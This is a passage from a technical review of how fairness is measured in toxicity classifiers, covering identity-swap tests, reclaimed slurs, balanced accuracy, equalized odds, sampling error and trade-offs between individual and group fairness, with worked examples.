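According to the 2020 paper, the gap on stereotyped sentences should stay high, but it fell to almost nothing. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues attribute this partly to stereotyped statements not always being hateful. That is a fair point, because a classifier shouldn't score groups differently when the stereotype is harmless. But the 2021 paper uses stereotyped sentences from the same collection and counts a smaller gap as better. Neither paper shows a classifier that became consistent on neutral sentences while staying sensitive to stereotypes.

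The formula has two other weaknesses. First, it excludes swaps in only one direction. If GPT-2 assigns a sentence a higher probability when it is about Muslims than when it is about Buddhists, the filter drops the swap from "Muslim" to "Buddhist" but keeps the reverse, so a post about Buddhists can bring the same pair back into training. Second, probability also depends on how common a word is, so replacing a rare identity word with a common one may pass the filter for reasons unrelated to meaning.

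In Dutch, the filter also let through bad grammar and odd phrases. In *Towards Fairness Assessment of Dutch Hate Speech Detection*, for example, "coming out as female" became "coming out as young". Hand-made lists of interchangeable words, sorted by category and part of speech, produced better grammar but still turned "speak Dutch" into "speak Latina". Classifiers trained on the two sets of swaps were equally accurate.

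Asking a newer language model directly whether two comments deserve the same verdict might work better, but Wang and colleagues found that these models often treat groups identically when they shouldn't, and that some methods for reducing bias can make this worse. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) improved results for ten models by having them identify the relevant differences between groups before deciding. Nobody seems to have tried this on identity swaps in toxicity classification.

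### Asking people

Dorner, Peychev and colleagues (2022), in *Human-Guided Fair Classification for Natural Language Processing*, put the question to crowd workers in the United States. Each worker saw a comment from Civil Comments next to a modified version and imagined a moderator deleting one but not the other. There were four possible answers:

- Deleting only one would be unfair.
- Deleting only the first would be unfair, but deleting only the second would be acceptable.
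- Deleting only the second would be unfair, but deleting only the first would be acceptable.
- Deleting either one alone would be acceptable.

Nine workers judged each of 240 pairs made by swapping words. They chose equal treatment in 85.9% of answers, and it was the majority answer for 97.5% of the pairs. This sample may understate how often a swap should change the verdict, because it covered only male and female, Christian and Muslim, and black and white, leaving out sexual orientation, and because most Civil Comments are harmless to begin with. In a second sample of 500 pairs, which covered more groups and included rewrites by language models, the majority wanted equal treatment for 78.8%. Some of the rest were failed rewrites rather than swaps that should change the verdict.

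People notice changes in tone that a rule would miss. In a harmless question about fishing trips, changing "You boys" to "You Hindus" makes the comment sound mocking, and workers often didn't require equal treatment for such pairs. But one person's answer is unreliable. Dorner and colleagues rechecked 500 doubtful pairs for which a single worker had required equal treatment. After two more workers judged each pair, the majority disagreed with the first worker on 47% of them.

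Human judgments are also expensive, so Dorner and colleagues trained a model on 5,490 judged pairs to predict the rest. At its best setting, it identified 47% of the pairs that people would exempt and wrongly exempted 13% of the others, for a balanced accuracy of 66.7%. Filtering the training swaps with a more cautious setting did not clearly improve fairness or accuracy. Filtering did help when the researchers added 10,000 bad pairs, each matching a toxic comment with an unrelated harmless one.

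The second and third answers contain information that the researchers didn't use in training. Many people would presumably say that a moderator who deletes "That's so straight" must also delete "That's so gay", but not the reverse. This supports a one-sided requirement:

f("That's so gay") ≥ f("That's so straight")

A full exemption would let a classifier flag the harmless sentence and pass the insult. The one-sided requirement rules that out.

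### Reclaimed slurs

Some people reclaim a slur aimed at their group and use it among themselves with pride or affection. "Queer", which is on the standard list of identity words, has been reclaimed this way. Reclaimed slurs are harder than other asymmetric cases because the same text can be friendly from one author and abusive from another, and swap tests use only the text.

Asking members of the targeted group doesn't settle the matter, because they often disagree with one another. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (Chance, Pattichis and colleagues, 2026), members of the targeted groups judged 300 posts, 100 each for the n-word, the f-word and the b-word. Their agreement was 0.06, 0.15 and 0.21 respectively, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is full agreement. Telling them to assume that the post's author belonged to the group barely raised their agreement about which posts to report.

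In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) used these posts to audit the kinds of systems that are replacing Perspective. They tested four general language models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3, and four moderation systems, including OpenAI's Omni-Moderation and the guard models ShieldGemma and WildGuard. They compared each system's label for a post, reclaimed or derogatory, with the annotators' majority view. Agreement ranged from -0.10 to 0.30 on a scale where 0 is chance. Agreement was worst for the n-word, where no system exceeded 0.04. WildGuard flagged every reclaimed use as harmful. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) likewise finds that language models' false positives about gay people cluster in reclaimed slurs and words with a second meaning.

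The audit then tested whether written instructions help. The researchers added a sentence to ShieldGemma's hate speech policy saying that reclaimed language isn't a violation. The average violation score fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses, but also by 0.06 for derogatory ones. For the n-word, the drops were nearly equal, at 0.15 and 0.13. The exemption therefore lowered scores for slurs in general, including abusive uses. ShieldGemma's F1 score for recognizing reclaimed uses still rose from 0.45 to 0.64, mainly because the model had been flagging too much and about 59% of the posts were reclaimed uses. Adding definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use improved the labels from GPT-4o, Omni-Moderation and Gemma 2, but worsened those from Llama 3 and a fourth general model.

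These results probably understate what a well-instructed current model could do. The systems mostly date from 2024, and WildGuard was built to screen requests to chatbots. The annotators also assumed that the author belonged to the group. The basic prompt didn't mention this but the prompt with definitions did, so some of the improvement may come from that information. No system can agree closely with a majority view when the annotators agree so little. Chance and Chang recommend leaving cases that depend on the speaker's identity to human reviewers and involving communities in writing the policy.

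### Building a list of exempt swaps

None of these methods is reliable enough to use alone, but a developer can combine them:

1. Write down the values behind the exemptions, for example whether a stereotype makes an insult worse, so that others can challenge them.
2. Draw up identity words for the society the site serves. The Dutch list includes Moroccans and leaves out Sikhs.
3. Search deliberately for asymmetric swaps. Ashktorab and colleagues saw none in the 97 swap experiments that practitioners devised or adapted. Good places to look are known insults, slogans and stereotypes, sentences where a language model strongly prefers one group, and toxic comments that a classifier stops catching after swap training.
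4. Show each candidate to several people, including members of the groups concerned, and offer the one-sided answers. Record the split as well as the majority.
5. Exempt a wording, not a pair of words. Exempting "gay" and "straight" everywhere would also excuse the classifier for its scores on "Some people are gay".
6. Replace equality with a one-sided requirement where possible, and test it alongside the ordinary swaps. Publish results with and without the exemptions, so that a long list can't hide a poor classifier.
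7. Date each entry and review it regularly, because usage changes.

Entries might look like this:

| Wording | Words compared | Requirement | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| "That's so ___" | "gay", "straight" | "Gay" scores at least as high | Common insult |
| "___ power" | "white", "black" | "White" scores at least as high | White supremacist slogan |
| "All ___ are terrorists" | "Muslims", "Buddhists" | Flag both; "Muslims" may score higher | Stereotype about one group |
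| "Queer" as a possible slur | "queer", any other word | None; send to a human reviewer | Depends on the author |

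## Measuring group fairness by balanced accuracy

To measure group fairness, a researcher compares the classifier's verdict on each comment with the label raters gave it. Unlike a swap test, this doesn't require deciding which pairs of comments deserve the same verdict, and it uses comments that people actually posted.

Researchers collect the comments that mention each identity, compute the classifier's balanced accuracy on each set (the average of its accuracy on toxic comments and its accuracy on non-toxic ones), and compare the results. A classifier is fair in this sense if its balanced accuracy is the same for every group. Exact equality is unrealistic, so studies report how much balanced accuracy differs between groups.

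### Summarizing the gaps

Ashktorab and colleagues take the absolute difference between each group's balanced accuracy and the classifier's balanced accuracy on all comments, then average these differences. The average was 6.0 percentage points for their standard classifier, a fine-tuned BERT model. *SenSeI* instead reports the standard deviation of the groups' balanced accuracies, which was 4.4 points for its ordinary classifier. Because the measures differ, we can't tell from these two numbers which classifier was fairer.

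Another option is to average the gaps between all pairs of groups. Gupta, De-Arteaga and Lease (2024), in *Fairness-Aware Multi-Group Target Detection in Online Discussion*, use pairwise gaps in training and report the largest one, between the best and worst groups. Their models detect which racial or ethnic groups a post is about, not whether it is toxic, but the gaps are calculated the same way. A conventionally trained model's balanced accuracy ranged from 65.0% for Native Americans to 86.9% for Black people. Calculations from the published figures for all seven groups give four values that a paper could report as the gap: 6.9 points for the mean absolute difference from the groups' average, 7.7 for the standard deviation, 10.1 for the average pairwise gap and 21.9 for the largest gap.

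The summaries can also rank classifiers differently. Take three invented classifiers, each with a balanced accuracy of 85% on all comments:

| Balanced accuracy on four groups | Mean difference from overall | Standard deviation | Average pairwise gap | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80%, 80%, 80%, 80% | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 80%, 80%, 90%, 90% | 5 | 5 | 6.7 | 10 |
| 75%, 85%, 85%, 95% | 5 | 7.1 | 10 | 20 |

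The first classifier does worse on all four groups than on comments in general, which is possible because most comments mention none of the groups. Only the comparison with the overall figure shows this. But that comparison gives the same result for all three classifiers, even though the third has a 20-point gap between its best and worst groups. Gupta and colleagues similarly object that measuring deviations from an average can mask large gaps between pairs of groups.

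All of these summaries can improve if the classifier gets worse on its best group. A study should therefore also report the lowest balanced accuracy of any group.

### Finding the comments about a group

The easiest way to find comments about a group is a keyword search. Ashktorab and colleagues, for example, define one group as all comments containing "african", "african american" or "black". Other researchers can repeat the search on any dataset and use the same words in a swap test. But a search for "black" also finds comments about black coffee and misses those that refer to Black people in other words.

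Searching for identity words can miss most of the comments that mention a group. The standard list of 50 identity words includes "female" but not "woman" or "she". Ashktorab and colleagues found "female" in 6,609 of the 1.8 million Civil Comments. Borkan and colleagues' raters read only 450,000 comments but marked 53,429 as mentioning the female gender. A model had picked some of those 450,000 as likely to mention an identity, but that can't explain a difference this large.

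The raters answered questions such as "What genders are referenced in the comment?" by choosing from a list. Borkan and colleagues kept the list short so that raters could answer accurately and each identity would have enough examples. The list covers gender, sexual orientation, religion, race or ethnicity, and disability, but not age or nationality, so the annotations can't be used to check how a classifier treats comments about old people or Canadians.

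Raters can also disagree about whether a comment mentions a group. *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention* (Surana, 2026) converts the raters' answers to yes or no at a cut-off of 0.5. If only a third of the raters see a reference to Muslims, the comment doesn't count as mentioning them. This cut-off is probably most likely to exclude veiled references. A keyword search misses all comments that attack a group without naming it, as Ashktorab and colleagues acknowledge.

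### Opposite errors can cancel out

Equalized odds is a stricter requirement than equal balanced accuracy. In the standard definition, which *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* (2025) sets out, the probability of each verdict must be the same across groups once the true label is known. For groups A and B, this means:

toxic accuracy(A) = toxic accuracy(B)

non-toxic accuracy(A) = non-toxic accuracy(B)

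If both equations hold, the averages must be equal too, so equalized odds implies equal balanced accuracy. The reverse isn't true. The difference in balanced accuracy between the two groups is half the sum of their differences in toxic and non-toxic accuracy, so it is zero whenever those two differences cancel out.

Suppose each group has 1,000 comments, of which 200 are toxic:

| | Group A | Group B |
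|---|---|---|
| Toxic accuracy | 95% | 75% |
| Non-toxic accuracy | 75% | 95% |
| Balanced accuracy | 85% | 85% |
| Harmless comments flagged | 200 | 40 |
| Toxic comments missed | 10 | 50 |

The classifier flags five times as many harmless comments about group A as about group B, and misses five times as much abuse of group B as of group A. Balanced accuracy is the same for both groups, so every summary of the gap between them is zero. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (2026) gives a medical example of the same problem with plain accuracy. A model is 85% accurate for each of three groups of patients, but its errors are mostly needless referrals in one group and life-threatening misdiagnoses in another.

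Balanced accuracy can hide the best-known fault of toxicity classifiers, which is a serious weakness in a measure used to evaluate them. A model that raises its score whenever "gay" appears will catch more of the toxic comments containing the word but also flag more of the harmless ones. Its accuracy rises on the toxic comments and falls on the non-toxic ones, so the two changes at least partly cancel in balanced accuracy.

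The two changes need not cancel completely. On comments containing "african", "african american" or "black", Ashktorab and colleagues' standard classifier had a toxic accuracy of 94.2% and a non-toxic accuracy of 59.5%. Its balanced accuracy was therefore

(94.2% + 59.5%) / 2 = 76.85%

or about 77%. This is nearly 13 points below its 89.6% on all comments, so balanced accuracy does reveal a problem here. When toxic accuracy is already high, it has little room to rise, while non-toxic accuracy can fall a long way. But the 77% doesn't show that the problem is false alarms, with two in five of the group's harmless comments flagged. Reporting toxic and non-toxic accuracy for each group solves this at almost no cost.

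Gupta and colleagues argue against equalized odds for their own task because it conflicts with equal plain accuracy. In their example, a model correctly identifies 80% of the posts about a group and 70% of the posts that aren't, for each of two groups. The first group is the subject of 100 out of 200 posts, and the second of 20 out of 200. Plain accuracy is 75% for the first group and 71% for the second. Balanced accuracy is 75% for both, so equalized odds doesn't conflict with equal balanced accuracy.

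They state that equalized odds and equal plain accuracy are compatible only if the groups come up equally often or the model guesses at random. But the two are also compatible if the model is right on, say, 80% of toxic posts and 80% of non-toxic posts in every group, because its plain accuracy is then 80% whatever share of a group's posts is toxic.

### Sampling error in small groups

"Bisexual" appears in only 110 Civil Comments, 22 of them toxic. A classifier's balanced accuracy on so few comments depends a lot on which comments happen to be in the dataset. The approximate 95% margin of error is

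1.96 × ½ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₀(1 − p₀)/n₀)

where p₁ is the accuracy on n₁ toxic comments and p₀ the accuracy on n₀ non-toxic ones. If both accuracies are about 80%, this gives

0.98 × √(0.16/22 + 0.16/88) ≈ 0.093

or about 9 points. A measured balanced accuracy of 80% is then compatible with a true figure anywhere from about 71% to 89%. The margin is wider than the average gap of 6.0 points that Ashktorab and colleagues report for their standard classifier. Most of it comes from the 22 toxic comments, and even an unlimited supply of harmless ones would only reduce it to about 8 points.

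The margin is even wider in practice, because the 110 comments come from the whole dataset and a test set with 30% of the data would contain only about 33 of them, 7 of them toxic. The margin would then be roughly 17 points. For "white", which appears in over 38,000 comments in the whole dataset, the margin at the same accuracies is about half a point.

Averaging across groups doesn't remove the problem. Even if a classifier is equally accurate on all groups, the measured accuracies will differ by chance, and the summaries count those differences as unfairness. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, show that the usual summaries therefore overstate the true gaps on average. For the variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, they derive the size of the error:

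expected measured variance = true variance + average squared standard error of the groups

The standard error for "bisexual" is about 4.8 points. If all nine groups were that small, a classifier with no true differences between them would typically show a standard deviation of nearly 5 points, more than the 4.4 in *SenSeI*. The groups in *SenSeI* were probably much larger, so chance is unlikely to explain most of the 4.4. Still, sampling error can make a classifier look less fair in a study with many small groups than in one with a few large groups.

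Lum and colleagues correct the variance by subtracting the average squared standard error. Bootstrapping, which estimates uncertainty by recalculating a result on many random resamples of the data, requires a second correction because resampling adds more chance variation. In simulations with 100 equally accurate groups, the 95% bootstrap intervals never contained the true variance of zero when only the first correction was used. With both corrections, they contained it more than 99% of the time. On real income data, ordinary intervals indicated clear differences in true positive rates by race and age, but the fully corrected intervals included zero.

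Some researchers leave small groups out. Surana drops groups with fewer than 50 test comments, including Hindus and atheists, and reports results for groups with between 83 and 566. Lum and colleagues warn that such exclusions can further marginalize already marginalized groups. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) proposes fairness metrics based on hypothesis tests, and finds that they encourage developers to collect more data. Collecting more data seems better than excluding groups, but until that happens, researchers can't draw firm conclusions about a group whose result has a 17-point margin of error.

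### Overlapping and pooled groups

A comment about gay Muslims belongs to two groups. *SenSeI* lets its groups overlap, so one mistake can lower the figures for both, and groups that people often mention together will tend to have similar results. Surana counts each comment only under the first identity mentioned, which keeps the groups separate but leaves the comment out of the other group. With either method, a classifier could do well on most comments about gay people and most comments about Muslims, but badly on comments about gay Muslims. Detecting this would require a separate group for comments that mention both identities, and such groups would usually be very small.

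Researchers can get larger groups by pooling identities. Ashktorab and colleagues used six pooled categories to train their group-fair classifier. One contained "gay", "lesbian" and "bisexual" along with "straight" and "heterosexual". If a classifier flags too many comments about gay people and too few about straight people, pooling averages the two errors. Ashktorab and colleagues left "straight" and "heterosexual" out of the group they showed to practitioners, which avoids this problem.

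The most common words also dominate a pooled category. In the religion category, "christian", "catholic" and "protestant" account for about 64% of the keyword matches and "sikh" for less than 1%. A classifier could get every comment about Sikhs wrong with almost no effect on the category's balanced accuracy. Pooling reduces sampling error, but the pooled score measures performance on comments about religion in general rather than on comments about a particular religious group.

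### Measures that ignore the threshold

A classifier's balanced accuracy depends on the threshold. Borkan and colleagues prefer measures that don't, because sites use the same scores with different thresholds and some use them only to sort comments. Their main measures are based on AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen toxic comment scores higher than a randomly chosen non-toxic one. They calculate it in three ways, using "background" for comments outside the group:

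| Measure | Toxic comments from | Non-toxic comments from | A low value indicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup AUC | The group | The group | Poor separation within the group |
| BPSN AUC (background positive, subgroup negative) | The background | The group | Likely false alarms about the group |
| BNSP AUC (background negative, subgroup positive) | The group | The background | Likely missed abuse of the group |

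The 43% result for "homosexual" in the first version of Perspective was a BPSN AUC. On the same synthetic sentences, its subgroup AUC was 98% and its BNSP AUC was 100%. The model separated toxic from harmless sentences about homosexual people almost perfectly, but it scored the harmless ones too high compared with toxic sentences about everyone else. Balanced accuracy at a single threshold can't measure these two properties separately.

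But a high AUC shows only that a good threshold exists, and the site may use a different one. Suppose every toxic comment scores above 0.6, harmless comments about one group score 0.55, and all other harmless comments score 0.2. All three AUCs are 100%. Yet a site with a threshold of 0.5 would flag every harmless comment about the group, giving a balanced accuracy of 50% for that group and 100% for the rest. Borkan and colleagues also propose two average equality gaps, which detect such shifts in the scores. For a site with a fixed threshold, balanced accuracy is more useful because it describes the decisions the site makes.

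### Calibration within groups

A classifier is calibrated within groups if, for each group, its scores match the share of comments that are toxic. Of the comments about Muslims that score 0.7, for example, about 70% should be toxic, and the same should be true for every other group. This matters most when moderators read the score as a probability. Surana found that a classifier with good overall calibration was significantly miscalibrated on all eight identity groups tested.

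Even when a classifier has the same toxic and non-toxic accuracy for two groups, its flags can be correct more often for one than the other. About 30% of Civil Comments containing "gay" are toxic, compared with 6% of those containing "canadian". Suppose a classifier has a toxic accuracy of 80% and a non-toxic accuracy of 95% for both groups. It satisfies equalized odds, but about 87% of the comments it flags in the "gay" group would be toxic, compared with about 51% in the "canadian" group. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) mathematically connects miscalibration within groups and unequal error rates. Both draw on a total "unfairness budget", which depends on the classifier's accuracy.

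Balanced accuracy is the better choice if the concern is how often the site wrongly removes harmless comments or leaves abuse up. Calibration is more relevant if moderators use the scores to decide which comments to review.

### Equal flagging rates

The simplest group requirement, usually called demographic parity, is that a classifier flag the same share of comments about each group. *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers* (2026) applies it to 56 language models that judged 2,000 Civil Comments prompts, half mentioning Black people and half White people. The paper argues that classifiers wrongly associate some groups with toxicity, so a fair one should flag both halves equally often.

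Even a perfect classifier fails the requirement to flag equal shares of each group's comments if the groups differ in how often comments are toxic. Of the comments that Borkan and colleagues' raters marked as mentioning homosexual people, 28.4% were toxic, compared with 13.7% of those marked as mentioning the female gender. A perfect classifier would have a balanced accuracy of 100% on both groups, but its flag rates would differ by 14.7 points. To close that gap, it would have to flag non-toxic comments that mention women or miss toxic comments that mention gay people.

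A useless classifier can also have nearly equal accuracy for the two groups. Among the 56 models, OPT-66B had a gap of only 0.2 points. Its accuracy was 29.5%, and 29.4% of the prompts were toxic, which suggests that it labeled nearly every prompt toxic. Its balanced accuracy would then also be nearly equal for the two groups, but at about 50%, which is no better than chance.

An advantage of equal flagging rates is that a site can check them without labels. Balanced accuracy assumes the labels are correct, as Borkan and colleagues acknowledge their own measures do. If raters wrongly call harmless comments about a group toxic, a classifier that copies their labels will have a balanced accuracy of 100% on that group. A large difference in flagging rates doesn't prove that a classifier is unfair, but it is a good reason to have people from the group reread a sample of the flagged comments.

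## When the two notions agree and when they conflict

A classifier can satisfy either notion of fairness and completely fail the other. Garg and colleagues show this with two identity words that never occur in the same contexts, where a context is everything in a comment except the identity word. Suppose that a site's users mention Canadians only when they discuss hockey and Muslims only when they discuss immigration. A classifier that is right about every comment they post is equally accurate for both groups and satisfies even equalized odds. But it could still wrongly change its verdict whenever a swap puts "Muslim" into a hockey comment or "Canadian" into an immigration comment, because nobody posts such comments.

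Conversely, a classifier could ignore identity words and classify every hockey comment correctly and every immigration comment incorrectly. Swapping identity words would never change its output, but its accuracy would be 100% on comments about Canadians and 0% on comments about Muslims.

Real contexts overlap much more than this, but they still differ between groups. Yoder, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *How Hate Speech Varies by Target Identity*, trained classifiers on hate speech against one group and tested them on hate speech against another. F1 scores often fell from over 70 to under 40, though the drop was smaller between groups in the same category, such as two religions. The words most typical of hate speech against each group often reflected stereotypes or history specific to that group. Contexts probably explain only part of the drop, because the posts still contained identity words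 and slurs, and some training sets were small, with fewer than 2,000 posts for Christians compared with nearly 28,000 for women.

### How contexts limit the group gap

If a classifier's verdict depends only on the context, any difference in its accuracy between two groups must come from differences in their contexts. This puts a limit on the difference. Let h(c) be 1 if the classifier flags context c and 0 if it doesn't, and let P_A(c) be the share of toxic comments about group A that have context c. Then

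toxic accuracy(A) = Σ P_A(c) × h(c)

toxic accuracy(A) − toxic accuracy(B) = Σ [P_A(c) − P_B(c)] × h(c)

where the sums run over all contexts. The difference is largest if the classifier flags exactly those contexts that are more common for group A. It then equals the total variation distance between the toxic contexts of the two groups:

TV(toxic) = ½ × Σ |P_A(c) − P_B(c)|

This distance is 0 if the groups have the same mix of contexts and 1 if they have no contexts in common. Each group's shares add up to 1, so group A's total excess in some contexts equals group B's total excess in others, and the factor of ½ avoids counting the same amount twice.

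The same argument applies to non-toxic comments. Balanced accuracy is the average of the two accuracies, so

balanced-accuracy gap ≤ ½ × [TV(toxic) + TV(non-toxic)]

A classifier whose verdicts never change when identity terms are swapped is therefore equally accurate for two groups if their toxic contexts match and their non-toxic contexts match. If the contexts differ, the formula gives only an upper bound on the accuracy gap.

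The limit is a special case of a theorem by Dwork and colleagues. If a classifier satisfies the Lipschitz condition, the shares of two groups that receive a given outcome can differ by at most the Earthmover distance between the groups. This is the smallest average distance that the members of one group would have to move to match the other. If identical contexts are at distance 0 and all others at distance 1, it becomes the total variation distance. Applying the theorem to toxic comments alone gives the limit on toxic accuracy.

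The total variation distance is almost useless for real comments if each exact wording counts as a separate context. Long comments are hardly ever identical, so the distance is close to 1 for any pair of groups, and the limit is close to 100 points. The distance is more informative if researchers sort comments into broad types, provided that the classifier does equally well for every group within each type.

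### An example with overt and veiled abuse

Take an invented classifier that ignores identity words. It catches 95% of overt abuse, such as insults and threats, but only 50% of veiled abuse, such as insinuations. It correctly leaves up 90% of harmless comments. The two groups receive different kinds of abuse:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of abuse that is overt | 90% | 30% |
| Share of abuse that is veiled | 10% | 70% |
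| Toxic accuracy | 90.5% | 63.5% |
| Non-toxic accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Balanced accuracy | 90.25% | 76.75% |

For group B, for example, accuracy on toxic text is 0.3 × 95% + 0.7 × 50% = 63.5%. The gap in balanced accuracy is 13.5 points, although no swap changes any verdict.

If the comments of each type are otherwise alike for the two groups, the total variation distance is 0.6 for toxic contexts and 0 for non-toxic ones. The limit on the gap is then 30 points. The actual gap is smaller because the classifier is better at catching overt abuse than veiled abuse by only 45 points:

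½ × 0.6 × (0.95 − 0.50) = 0.135

If we treat the catch rates as each comment's probability of being flagged and set the distance between overt and veiled comments to 0.45, the Earthmover distance is 0.6 × 0.45 = 0.27. This equals the 27-point difference in toxic accuracy, so the general version of the limit is exact here.

The developer could shrink the gap by using a lower threshold for comments about group B. Suppose this raises toxic accuracy for group B to 80% and lowers non-toxic accuracy to 85%. Balanced accuracy for the group rises to 82.5%, and the gap falls from 13.5 to 7.75 points. If 200 of every 1,000 comments about group B are toxic, the site catches 33 more abusive comments and flags 40 more harmless ones.

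But the verdict now depends on the identity word. If the thresholds are 0.5 for group A and 0.3 for group B, a comment that scores 0.4 stays up if it mentions group A and gets flagged if it mentions group B. About 5% of harmless comments score between the thresholds, as do 16.5% of the toxic comments about group B. Prediction consistency therefore falls, but the swap gap is still zero because the scores themselves don't depend on the identity word.

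Dwork and colleagues propose a similar compromise for cases where equal outcomes matter and the groups are very different. Their method keeps the Lipschitz condition within each group, relaxes it between groups, and tries to match each member of one group with similar members of the other. They warn that requiring both equal outcomes and the full Lipschitz condition may leave only trivial classifiers that treat everybody alike.

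In this example, however, the developer has a better option, which is to improve the detection of veiled abuse. If the classifier caught 80% of it instead of 50%, balanced accuracy would rise to 91.75% for group A and 87.25% for group B. The gap would fall to 4.5 points, and swaps would still not change any verdict. A classifier that made no mistakes would satisfy both notions, as long as no swap changed whether a comment was toxic. The conflict therefore depends on the classifier's errors, and it tends to matter most where the classifier performs poorly.

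### Separating the identity effect from the composition effect

A group gap can have two parts. The identity effect comes from the identity word itself, and the composition effect comes from differences in the rest of the comments about each group. To separate them, write T(a, A) for the share of toxic comments about group A that the classifier flags, and T(b, A) for the share it flags after a researcher replaces group A's word with group B's word in the same comments. The gap in toxic accuracy is then

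T(a, A) − T(b, B) = [T(a, A) − T(b, A)] + [T(b, A) − T(b, B)]

The first bracket is the identity effect because it compares different words in the same contexts, and the second is the composition effect because it compares the same word in different contexts. Researchers can do the same for non-toxic comments. They need only a labeled test set and a list of words to swap, though they should leave out swaps that change whether the comment is toxic.

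For the classifier that ignores identity words, the identity effect is zero, and the whole 27-point gap in toxic accuracy is a composition effect. The two effects can also cancel. Suppose another classifier performs the same on comments about group A but catches 88.6% of veiled abuse of group B, perhaps because it saw many examples in training. Toxic accuracy for group B is now

0.3 × 95% + 0.7 × 88.6% ≈ 90.5%

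which is the same as for group A. Non-toxic accuracy is still 90% for both, so the classifier satisfies equalized odds as well as equal balanced accuracy. But it catches 50% of veiled abuse of group A and 88.6% of the same abuse of group B. At least 38.6% of veiled comments must therefore get a different verdict when the identity word changes.

The size of each effect depends on which group the swapped comments are about. In this example, swapping the toxic comments about group A gives effects of −3.9 and +3.9 points, because only 10% of those comments are veiled. Swapping the toxic comments about group B, 70% of which are veiled, gives effects of −27 and +27 points. A study should therefore report the calculation in both directions.

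Garg and colleagues' results suggest that both effects occur in real toxicity classifiers. They replaced each identity word on the training list with the same placeholder in one model's input, so its swap gap for those words was zero. Compared with the baseline, the average difference in non-toxic accuracy between pairs of identity words fell from 8.4 to 3.9 points, but the difference in toxic accuracy rose from 8.2 to 11.4. A plausible explanation is that identity words had caused many of the baseline's false alarms about particular groups but had also helped it detect abuse. Some of the remaining differences are probably due to chance, since certain identity words are rare.

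### Setting the weight of gender words to zero

Chen, Ji and Evans (2024), in *Addressing Both Statistical and Causal Gender Fairness in NLP Models*, ran an experiment that nearly isolates the two effects. They used nearly 400,000 online biographies to train a model that predicts which of 28 occupations a person has. The bag-of-words model ignores word order, gives each word a weight for each occupation, and adds up the weights. They could therefore make the model more or less sensitive to gender words, such as pronouns, by multiplying those words' weights by a number w.

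They measured two gaps for each occupation. The group gap is the difference between how often the model correctly identifies women and men in that occupation. The swap gap is the same difference when the researchers give each biography female words and then male words. (Unlike the swap gap for toxicity scores, it has a sign, so it shows which gender the model favors.)

With w set to zero, the swap gap was necessarily zero for every occupation, but the group gap remained for most. Larger weights generally increased both gaps, and negative weights reversed their direction. The two gaps changed with w in similar ways and differed mainly in where they started. This is roughly what one would expect if changing w changes only the identity effect and leaves the composition effect as a fixed offset.

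The two effects sometimes had opposite signs. The model identified female pastors more often than male ones even though female words lowered its score for pastor, because something else in the women's biographies more than offset those words. When Chen and colleagues increased the weights of the female words, the gap reversed to favor men. In fine-tuned BERT and ALBERT models, the two measures also differed on which gender the model favored in a few occupations. The swap gap was closer to zero than the group gap for nearly all occupations, which suggests that the composition effect was usually larger.

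Apart from the different task, the experiment has two limitations as a guide to toxicity classifiers. First, the group gap at w = 0 includes the effect of any gendered words missing from the researchers' list, so a longer list would move some of the composition effect into the identity effect. Second, Chen and colleagues changed the weights after training. A model trained without gender words might rely more on other clues to gender, and its group gap could be larger or smaller.

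### Why the two measures disagree

The simplest cause of disagreement is a difference in context between the two groups' comments. The group gap then remains even after a researcher puts the same identity word into both groups' comments. Both measures are working correctly. The swap test shows that the identity word isn't causing the gap, and the group gap shows that the classifier still serves one group worse.

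Asymmetric swaps cause a different problem, because the swap test requires the same verdict on two comments that should get different ones. Suppose people write the same sentences about gay and straight people, and 10% of the toxic comments about gay people are like "That's so gay", which is harmless with "straight". The two groups then appear in the same contexts overall, but their toxic contexts differ. A classifier that passes the swap test must get one version of each such comment wrong. If it leaves both up, its accuracy on toxic comments about gay people can't exceed 90%. Exempting such wordings from the swap test removes this conflict.

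The two notions can also disagree because opposite errors cancel out in balanced accuracy. In the earlier example, toxic accuracy was 95% for one group and 75% for the other, and non-toxic accuracy was the reverse. If the groups' contexts match, swapping the groups must change the verdict on at least 20% of toxic comments and at least 20% of non-toxic comments. This disagreement comes from the averaging, so the classifier would fail equalized odds as well as the swap test.

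A real classifier can have all of these problems at once, so a researcher who finds a disagreement should check for each. They can label a sample of the swapped comments to find asymmetric swaps, compute separate accuracies to find canceling errors, and use the decomposition above to measure the remaining disagreement.

### Theorems about statistical parity

*Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (2026), a review of the general literature, describes the two notions as "often mathematically incompatible". It argues that strict equality between groups often requires treating similar individuals differently. This is true of some group requirements, but it doesn't apply directly to balanced accuracy.

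Xu and Strohmer (2024), in *On the (In)Compatibility Between Group Fairness and Individual Fairness*, study statistical parity (also called demographic parity), which here requires predictions to have the same distribution in every group. They consider the adjustment to a model's predictions that achieves parity with the smallest average squared change. They prove that, under mild assumptions, this adjustment violates the Lipschitz condition however large the constant L is, unless the original predictions already satisfied parity. The same is true of partial adjustments that give up some parity for smaller changes.

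For example, suppose comments about group A have an average toxicity score of 0.4 and comments about group B an average of 0.2, with the same spread. The smallest adjustment that achieves parity lowers every score for group A by 0.1 and raises every score for group B by 0.1. If two versions of a comment, one mentioning group A and the other group B, both scored 0.3 before the adjustment, they score 0.2 and 0.4 after it. This violates the condition, which requires versions that started with the same score to end with the same score.

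Adding random noise to the adjusted scores doesn't help if the noise averages out to zero, but allowing a tolerance can. Xu and Strohmer consider a looser condition, under which inputs less than ε apart must get outputs less than δ apart. The best adjustment is guaranteed to satisfy this condition if no prediction moves by more than (δ − ε)/2. In the example, scores move by 0.1, so the guarantee requires δ to be at least 0.2 larger than ε. That is a very generous tolerance for a swap test, since a difference of 0.2 can easily change a verdict.

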